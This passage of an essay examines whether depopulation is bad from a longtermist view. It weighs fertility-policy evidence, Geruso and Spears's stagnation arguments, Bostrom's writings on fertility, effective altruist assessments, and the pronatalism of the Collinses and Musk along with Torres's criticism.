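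The number of countries with policies to raise births grew from 19 in 1986 to 55 in 2015, according to *Replacement Fertility* (2024). Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, conclude that such policies can shift annual birth rates a lot while barely changing how many children women have over their lives, since many parents just have the same children sooner. Romania banned abortion and made contraception almost unobtainable, but completed fertility did not change. Sweden, Denmark, Norway and Finland spend twice as large a share of national income on family benefits as the United States does, yet none of them had a higher birth rate than the United States in 2019.

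Policy has done more to lower fertility than to raise it. Geruso and Spears write in the draft that coercive policies did terrible harm without changing overall fertility, but a newer study by Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues finds that China's 1970s campaign for later marriage and fewer children cut fertility by almost one birth per woman. Nobody has shown that a policy can raise fertility by a comparable amount. This record gives no grounds for confidence that any known policy would restore replacement fertility, but it doesn't show that help for parents adds no children.

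### Whether a small population is a dangerous one

Geruso and Spears think that good lives are worth adding for their own sake, but in their chapter they set this aside and argue that a shrinking population could stop humanity from ever reaching a good long-run future. A smaller economy supports fewer specialists, such as molecular biologists. It also produces fewer ideas, which matters because everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) showed that in standard growth models living standards stagnate when the population shrinks towards zero.

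The third mechanism directly concerns extinction. Deflecting an asteroid costs the same whether it threatens ten billion people or ten million. If both populations had the same wealth per person, a 0.1% tax on the larger one would raise twice as much as a 50% tax on the smaller.

The economic effects of low birth rates are disputed. Marois and Lutz (2026), in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, agree that low birth rates may last but think they could benefit the economy. The asteroid example is limited because it applies to natural threats, while the larger dangers come from human inventions. A larger population would have more people to defend against an engineered pandemic, but also more people able to start one. Geruso and Spears say in a footnote that they ignore threats that a larger population might make more likely.

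Slower progress alone would not matter much by Bostrom's measure. If depopulation delayed space settlement by 500 years, the loss would equal that from a one-in-two-million increase in the probability of extinction. The case for worrying therefore depends on the possibility that a small population might never settle space. Geruso and Spears claim only that this might happen, and nobody has estimated the probability.

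### Whether birth rates could recover

In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a hostile review of Geruso and Spears's 2025 book *After the Spike*, Dave Karpf denies that anyone can forecast what families will want a century from now. He imagines about four billion people in 2175 living among homes and cities built for ten billion, and suggests that the extra space might lead them to have slightly more children. He also rejects the comparison with climate change that Geruso and Spears often draw, because every tonne of carbon makes the later problem harder, whereas a low birth rate now does not stop future generations from choosing larger families.

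Geruso and Spears answer that no known force pulls fertility back towards two children per woman. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for 50 years and has not returned to it. Customs, housing and careers may also adapt to small families, making it harder to return to larger ones. Geruso and Spears cite an estimate by the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková of a 90% chance that world fertility will still be below replacement in 2300, and they argue that a 10% chance of avoiding a danger is no reason to ignore it.

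The later fertility returns to replacement, the smaller the population that remains. In *Long-term population projections*, Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024) modelled a population that settles at about 8 billion if the return begins in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if it begins in 2175. The loss is permanent only if fertility then stays at replacement. At 2.5 children per woman, a population of 3 billion would be back to 8 billion in about five generations. Karpf is right that the decline is reversible in principle, and his doubts about a 90% forecast reaching to 2300 are reasonable. But his scenario is still a guess, and it requires people to behave unlike those in any low-fertility country on record.

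Some people expect birth rates to recover because of groups that already have large families, such as the Amish. If their children inherit the preference for large families, these groups will make up a growing share of humanity and eventually raise average fertility. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* describes a model in which high-fertility preferences inevitably become dominant if children faithfully inherit them from their parents.

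In practice, family size is only weakly inherited. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* finds that each extra sibling goes with about 4% more children, so a person with four more siblings than average would have only about 17% more children. Geruso and Spears add that high fertility used to mean six children and now often means 2.5. According to a summary of their related work in After the Spike's *Related Research*, depopulation is likely under any model of inheritance if even the high-fertility groups come to prefer families below replacement size.

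These replies are strong for the next few centuries. In one simulation that Geruso and Spears cite, a small group with very high fertility took around seven centuries to have a major effect on world population. That is a long time in demography, but Bostrom's argument concerns millions of years. If any group keeps its fertility above replacement and most of its children stay in the group, it will eventually dominate, and population will again grow until resources limit it, as Malthus described.

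### Machines as researchers and as people

Depopulation would matter less if machines took over research, or if digital minds made up most of the future population. Geruso and Spears considered the second possibility in their draft, along with artificial wombs and synthetic nannies. They asked whether anyone should be confident that such things will arrive in the next 300 years, before the number of scientists collapses, and wrote that depopulation could happen first.

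In the 1.66 projection, births do not fall below 20 million a year until 2345. If machines that could take over the research took two centuries to develop, they would still be ready more than a hundred years before then, though the number of people able to build them would already be shrinking.

A child born in 2026 who starts work at 22 will do so in 2048. If machines do most of the research by then, an extra person will bring settlement forward by far less than the estimated 0.16 seconds, because that estimate assumes progress depends on the number of people. Having too few molecular biologists would also be less of a concern. If AI stalls, both the estimate and the concern become relevant again, so any case for births as a source of progress depends partly on how likely AI is to stall.

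Machines that do research need not be conscious, so whether digital minds could replace future people is a separate question. If they can, their number will depend on computers and energy, and no one will have to raise them. Resources would limit this population, as in the Malthusian model, so one more human birth today would not make it larger. If conscious digital minds are impossible, a vast future population would need human parents. Its size would then depend on how many children people have centuries from now, which a birth in 2026 can hardly influence.

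## What longtermists, pronatalists and critics have said

Bostrom wrote about birth rates in two other texts, one a year before *Astronomical Waste* and one a year after. Neither calls for more births, but critics have used one of them to link him with people who do.

### Bostrom's remarks on fertility

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted the ways humanity could lose its future. In one group, which he called "crunches", people survive but never develop much further. The third crunch he listed was "dysgenic" pressures. He wrote that an advanced society may need enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people seemed to be having fewer children. Over a very long time, he suggested, humans might become less clever and more fertile.

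This worry concerns who has children, so it could arise even if total births were growing. Bostrom also gave reasons to doubt it. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century, though he added that it was unclear whether the rise reflected real gains in ability. He expected that parents would soon be able to choose some of their children's genes, and he argued that human evolution is so slow that other developments would probably make the issue irrelevant. He thought crunches much less likely than sudden extinction and said they should not dominate anyone's thinking.

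He wrote even less about the number of births. He left "gradual loss of human fertility" off his list of extinction threats because it seemed too unlikely, and he thought it unlikely that people would collectively decide to stop reproducing. But he wrote that crunches would need closer study if technological and economic development slowed substantially. Anyone who agrees with Geruso and Spears that depopulation could cause stagnation can cite that remark.

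In Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022), the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, quotes the passage on dysgenics and concludes that we should worry about it "just as much" as about nuclear war. Bostrom's article contradicts this. It ranks nuclear war second among the sudden extinctions, which he considered far more likely than crunches. Torres quotes the remark about genetic engineering but omits the rise in IQ scores and the sentence about the issue becoming moot. The complaint that the passage resembles eugenics is fairer. Bostrom did treat higher fertility among less accomplished people as a possible threat to civilisation, and he mentioned genetic selection by parents as one remedy.

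Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explained small families as a temporary mismatch between human instincts and modern conditions. People evolved to want sex and to enjoy raising children, but few want as many descendants as possible. He expected that if technology and society stayed frozen, humans would evolve a direct desire for offspring or an aversion to birth control, and he thought culture might change sooner than genes. His example was the Hutterites, a religious group that opposes birth control and averaged nine children per woman. Bostrom (2009) returned to the Hutterites and wrote that under frozen conditions "Malthus would eventually be vindicated".

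In 2004, Bostrom worried that the population could grow too fast. Human minds copied onto computers, known as uploads, could reproduce almost instantly because a copy needs no childhood. He suggested that their number might double within days. Even at one doubling a week, copies of a single upload would outnumber the people on Earth in under eight months. No economy could keep up, even if civilisation spread through space at the speed of light, because exponential growth eventually outpaces any expansion of territory. Incomes would fall towards subsistence unless society limited reproduction. Bostrom argued that only a single worldwide authority could control such pressures in the long run, though he left open which policies make sense now.

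### More births as a charitable cause

Effective altruists look for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money, and some have asked on their forum whether any of it should go toward raising birth rates. One member took up the question after hearing a podcast with Simone and Malcolm Collins, an American couple who campaign for larger families. Like the forum post about malaria nets, the member's calculation treats creating a life as worth about as much as saving one. The member estimated that saving a life in Nigeria costs about $3,100 and that one extra American birth, achieved through subsidies, costs about $300,000, which would be enough to save almost a hundred lives in Nigeria.

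Changing regulations might be much cheaper. Some American families don't have a third child because three car seats won't fit in the back of their car, and by one estimate car seat rules prevent 8,000 births a year. At $3,100 each, those births would be worth about $25 million a year, so a successful lobbying campaign that cost less could compete with malaria charities. The calculation leaves out the children the seats protect, and the member acknowledged that most people would rather save an existing child than add a new one. The member also ranked existential risk higher, because whether there are 9, 10 or 11 billion people in 2100 seemed to matter much less to the very long run.

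A group of effective altruists reached the same ranking in a longer assessment in November 2022, when the world population passed eight billion. They assumed both longtermism and the total view, which favour births. American income per person had grown by about 2% a year for six decades, and population growth explained only 0.3 percentage points of that. Moving more people into research seemed more promising to them. About 1% of Americans work in research, and if that share grew by 2% a year, it would reach 6% in 90 years. The group also thought it more likely than not that digital minds would exist within a thousand years, after which biological births would hardly affect the size of the population. They concluded that extra births are good on balance, but that the benefits are orders of magnitude smaller than those of the best causes.

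They did find one way in which a larger population today might have a permanent effect. A future generation could agree to hold the population at whatever size makes the average person happiest. If that size was somewhat flexible, starting with more people might leave the population permanently larger. In an illustrative calculation, the group gave this outcome a 10% chance and assumed it would have a tenth as much wellbeing as a future planned to maximize total wellbeing.

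The group said that evidence of a decline lasting many centuries could change their minds. They expected evolution to end any decline within a couple of centuries, but in the simulation that Geruso and Spears cite, this took about seven. That result weakens the group's case for a quick recovery but not their point about digital minds.

### Chappell's warning about extinction

Chappell goes further than either assessment. When he recommended *After the Spike* to forum readers in 2025, he called below-replacement fertility "perhaps the simplest and most probable extinction risk around". He also endorsed the book's argument that more people produce more ideas, so his case concerns the economy as well as the distant future.

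Extinction by this route would be very slow. In the projection based on the American birth rate, births eventually halve about once a century. At that pace, they would take another 1,300 years to fall from 10 million a year to 1,000, so the trend would have to continue for more than 1,700 years. Chappell replied to doubters that uncertainty is no reason to dismiss the only threat currently on course to cause extinction. He is right that nobody can guarantee a reversal, but a risk that leaves so much time to respond is less urgent than one that could kill everyone this century.

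A researcher who had worked with Geruso and Spears raised a harder problem in the discussion. Suppose humanity will die out soon after it invents a dangerous technology, and that the invention requires the progress made over 200 billion human lives. About 120 billion people have been born so far, which leaves 80 billion. At 140 million births a year, the technology arrives in about 570 years, and at 70 million, in about 1,140. The same number of people live in both cases, so a higher birth rate only makes extinction come sooner. This applies Ord's worry about end dates to births. The researcher still leaned towards thinking that depopulation is bad, because the result depends on how population affects progress and on which risks humanity faces.

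Forum readers could vote on whether depopulation is bad, and those who explained their votes ranged from 80% disagreement to 90% agreement. One opponent pointed out that doubling the population would also double the 280 million people who live with depression and the 700,000 who die by suicide each year. Other opponents thought that different problems mattered more. As one reader noted, a vote of 80% disagreement could mean that depopulation is good or that it hardly matters. Because readers chose whether to vote, the result is weak evidence of what effective altruists in general think and no evidence of what the wider public thinks. Even a representative poll could only measure how many people think astronomical waste is a reason for more births, not whether they are right.

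### The Collinses and the fear of a takeover

According to passages forum members quoted from an article about their movement, the Collinses and their allies fear that low birth rates in rich countries will destroy cultures, break economies and eventually bring down civilisation. They also believe that genes partly determine political values, so they argue that support for gay rights and women's education could disappear if the people who hold those values have few children. They hope that durable cultures will one day build an "interplanetary empire" that no single asteroid could destroy.

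The Collinses appeal to the economy, culture and the far future. But their argument about the far future depends on which cultures will reproduce, which Bostrom's calculation doesn't consider, since it counts a good life the same whoever lives it. In *Highway to Hell*, an interview with Torres by Population Balance, a group that campaigns against overpopulation, the host Nandita Bajaj says the couple plan for each of their descendants to have at least eight children for 11 generations, after which the family would outnumber everyone alive today. The arithmetic is correct, since 8¹¹ is about 8.6 billion. But almost every descendant would have to cooperate, and people inherit family size only weakly.

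Some forum members feared that the pronatalist movement would take over longtermism. One warned that its supporters were well funded and openly hoped to become a dominant faction among effective altruists. This member wanted a flourishing future for all of humanity and did not want to share a movement with people preoccupied with genetic improvement and Western birth rates. Another member answered that parents feel they have a stake in the future, so more parents might mean more people who care about the long term, but did not think encouraging births was a particularly effective way to spread longtermism.

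Speaking from memory in the interview, Torres says that the Collinses' organisation received hundreds of thousands of dollars from leading longtermists such as Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. If so, the fear of a takeover had some basis. But a shared donor doesn't make one cause follow from the other, because a donor can support two causes for different reasons.

### What Musk has endorsed

Elon Musk is the most famous person to have promoted both Bostrom's article and higher birth rates. According to Salon, on 24 May 2022 he retweeted someone else's post, which linked to *Astronomical Waste* and called it "Likely the most important paper ever written." Deccan Herald's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania* reports that Musk reposted the link "with this line", which could lead readers to think the words were his. Retweeting the post suggests that he approved of it,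 but it is weaker evidence than a statement of his own.

Musk (2022) wrote "This is a close match for my philosophy" above an announcement of MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. So he has endorsed longtermism in his own words, but Bostrom's article only by sharing it.

Musk usually argues for having more children by warning that civilisation will collapse. In 2022 he called low birth rates a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming, and in April 2025, as Reason's *The Depopulation Bomb* reports, he posted that they "will end civilization". He has also said that without enough people for Earth there will not be enough for Mars, where he wants to build a city as insurance against disasters on Earth. He does not mention the lives lost to delay in any of these statements. He comes closest to the total view when he says he wants to expand "the scope and scale of consciousness", but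 the reason he gives is that more minds would understand the universe better.

Bostrom told a reporter that Musk seemed to think for himself rather than follow any one school. But Musk recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and part of his $10 million donation to the Future of Life Institute, a technology-safety group, helped fund Bostrom's research centre at Oxford. These links make some influence plausible, but they do not show that the 2003 article shaped Musk's views on births. Even if it did, he could have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

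### Torres and the charge of panic

In the Population Balance interview, Bajaj spoke of "depopulation panic" and called longtermists "extremely pronatalist". Torres made a narrower claim, that longtermists and parts of the political right share this fear for different reasons. Longtermists worry that fewer people will mean less innovation, while some on the right fear that immigrants will replace them. Torres also thinks longtermism naturally leads to a demand for more people, because it implies that every possible future life that would be good should exist.

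That last claim turns a ranking of outcomes into a duty that the total view alone does not imply. The claim about innovation fits Chappell and MacAskill, who fears that a shrinking population will bring stagnation. It doesn't fit Bostrom's writings from 2002 to 2004, or the effective altruists who examined population growth and declined to make it a priority. Torres also notes that MacAskill suggests AI could replace missing workers, which would make births less important to longtermists.

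Geruso and Spears come closest to the position Torres describes, since they argue for more people than current trends would produce. But as Reason reports, they want the population to stabilise and admit that they have no solution. They explain falling birth rates mainly by what parents give up, which grows as work, travel and entertainment improve, even if childcare is free and men and women are equal. They hope for societies where it is easier to combine parenting with the rest of a good life, and they reject any requirement to have a baby.

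Jacobin's *Why Should We Worry About Declining Birth Rates?* calls Geruso and Spears "Elon Musk–funded economists" and their philosophy questionable, though it accepts that their projection for world population is plausible. Musk's funding is a reason to check their work carefully, but it can't settle whether depopulation would be bad. Geruso and Spears also worry that demagogues will use low birth rates to promote nationalism and control over women, which is close to the alliance that alarms Torres.
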